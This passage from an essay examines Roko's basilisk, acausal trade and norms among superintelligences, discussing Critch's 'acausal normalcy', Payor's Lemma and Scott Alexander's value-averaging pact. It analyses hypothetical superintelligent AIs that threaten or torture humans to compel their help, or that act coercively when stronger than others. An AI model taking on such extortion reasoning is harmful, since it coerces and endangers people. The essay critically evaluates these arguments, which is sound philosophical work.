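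However, the existence of a superintelligence is only the first of Roko's seven premises. A donor's gift also has to affect whether the AI punishes her, and the objections about prediction, refusal and rival threats make that doubtful. If the chance that her gift has this effect is as low as one in 10²⁴, the figure from Soares's discussion of trade, then giving up 100 units makes sense only to avoid a punishment worse than 10²⁶ units, and the argument becomes a Pascal's mugging.

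The basilisk is also weaker than the mugging in one respect, because a benevolent AI has to count the suffering it causes, while a mugger can name any number he likes and lose nothing by it. In the earlier example, the extra compliance was worth 20 units per person threatened, and the AI had to punish 70% of them. If those are units of human welfare, the threat does more harm than good once the punishment is worse than about 29 units, even if carrying it out does no other harm. The more terrible the punishment, the less likely a benevolent AI is to threaten it, and this isn't an ad hoc adjustment like Pascal's. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that is indifferent to suffering, but Roko's AI was benevolent.

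### Norms among many agents

If there are many distant agents, they might converge on rules for how to treat each other instead of making demands that cancel out. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch argued that such norms matter more than deals between any two agents.

Critch starts from the usual story, in which two civilizations simulate each other and agree on a trade, such as paperclips for animal welfare. He prefers arguments to simulations, and he also thinks that looking for one partner that likes paperclips would be inefficient. A civilization would do better to produce something that many others value, so that all of them have reason to reward it. He adds that civilizations can influence what others accept, for example by refusing to take part in certain kinds of trade. He calls the result an acausal society, as opposed to an acausal economy.

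Working out its norms would mean asking what agents who think about how they ought to behave would agree on. Critch thinks moral philosophers have long been doing roughly this. His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a yard or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Getting consent before entering someone's home is a norm of this kind, unlike copying this season's fashions. He suggests that civilizations should likewise get each other's consent before filling each other's surroundings with copies of themselves, and that someone who is allowed to influence your beliefs should give you true and helpful ones. Acausal blackmail would be hard to reconcile with norms like these.

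Critch, who has proved theorems about the feasibility of acausal trade, believes that no powerful information hazard about it survives careful reasoning. In the terms used earlier, he thinks little harm depends on the idea being correct. But several people had told him that thinking about acausal trade had harmed the mental health of people they knew, which he blames on a habit of dwelling on the worst possible trades.

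His own theorems include the one about programs like FairBot. The essay also relies on Payor's Lemma, a simpler result by James Payor. Let x be the sentence "everyone in the group follows the norm", and let S be the sentence "if x has a proof, then x is true". Suppose one can prove that if S has a proof, everyone in the group follows the norm.

1. If x is true, then so is S, because an "if" statement is true whenever its second part is. Anyone with a proof of x can therefore turn it into a proof of S.
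2. A proof of S would lead everyone to follow the norm, making x true. So if x has a proof, x is true.
3. That is exactly what S states, so steps 1 and 2 prove S.
4. Since S has a proof, everyone follows the norm.

Each member can thus make their support conditional on everyone else's without circular reasoning. Unlike the FairBot argument, the proof doesn't need a sentence that refers to itself. Critch thinks moral reflection has a similar structure, in which a person considers whether a norm would hold up if everyone considered it this way, and supports it if it would.

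But the lemma applies to any norm. If x were "everyone punishes people who didn't help to create them", and the agents were disposed to do that on finding a proof of S, the same four steps would work. The lemma also assumes that the agents already have the right disposition and can prove things about each other, so it doesn't show that distant superintelligences are like this. Critch argues for kind norms separately, on the grounds that boundaries are fundamental to the existence of moral beings and so most would agree to respect them, but he leaves the full argument to another occasion. His claim about information hazards is also his own unproved judgement. One reader who was unmoved by the essay asked whether it would still count as normal if people who took these ideas seriously spent most of their resources on acausal dealings.

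Even if the norms exist, they may not cover humans. The worried user suggested that superintelligences might agree not to do horrible things to each other and still have no qualms about torturing people, much as people have none about killing microbes with soap. A commenter on Critch's essay thought humanity was too unprepared for the existing norms to matter: "What's normal for the jungle is not normal for the foolish explorers it consumes." Critch largely agreed. He had written that AI systems probably wouldn't discover and obey such norms automatically, and that the norms wouldn't save humanity from extinction.

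Another commenter pointed out that a weak agent will gladly cooperate if the alternative is being crushed, but that an agent that knew it was stronger than all the others would probably have no interest in cooperating. Perhaps no agent can ever be sure it is the strongest, and others might punish it for breaking the norms even if doing so harmed them somewhat. The commenter saw no reason to expect these considerations to offset the advantages of power exactly, and guessed that the norms would give the powerful somewhat more weight.

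A norm against extortion could still protect people indirectly. In the example where punishing refusal gains the AI 13 units, it loses 10 units with each punishment. If other agents' disapproval raised that loss to 30, the policy would leave the AI 1 unit worse off on average (0.2 × 100 − 0.7 × 30), and the AI would have no reason to threaten anyone. This works only if the other agents care how the AI treats humans and the AI cares what they think.

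### From acausal trade to the moral law

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, reached an even more comforting conclusion in his 2018 essay on acausal trade and God. He published it on April Fools' Day and joked that this was the one day an atheist could speculate about God and claim to be kidding.

Part of the argument uses what Alexander calls a values handshake. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, another wants thumbtacks, and both know that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. Rather than fight, they can rewrite themselves into a single AI that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

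1. Every logically coherent universe exists, and many of them produce a superintelligence that takes control.
2. These superintelligences can't reach each other, but they can work out which others exist and what they want. They all gain by joining a pact in which each adopts an average of everyone's values.
3. Some members are weaker than others. As in the counterfactual mugging, each reasons that it might have been one of the weak ones, so the pact gives the weak more weight than their power would earn them.
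4. The members end up maximizing the total welfare of everyone willing to join, which is what utilitarians take the moral law to be.

The result is a single being, spread over all possible universes, that is identical to the moral law. It might care about people in universes it doesn't control, partly because they may one day build a superintelligence that joins the pact. It could reward those who behaved well by continuing their lives in a simulation from the moment they die. Alexander compares this to Roko's basilisk, except that the being asks you only to be a good person.

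Much like the basilisk, his argument involves a superintelligence that predicts people, deals with them acausally and can simulate them. It reaches a different conclusion because of what he assumes about the agents' values and how they bargain, and those assumptions are open to doubt. A very powerful superintelligence might do better outside the pact, and it has a reason to favour the weak only if it chooses its policy as though it didn't know its own strength. The members would also have to agree on how to average their values, and they could disagree about that much as Kokotajlo's two AIs disagreed about fairness and ended up at war. If some members wanted others to suffer, the averaged values would also include that aim to some extent.

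Someone who finds Alexander's story about as plausible as Roko's has another rival threatener to consider, since a being identical to the moral law might disapprove of helping to build an AI that tortures people. But anyone who already meant to behave decently would have to change little to meet its demands, so they can do as it asks without first working out whether it exists.
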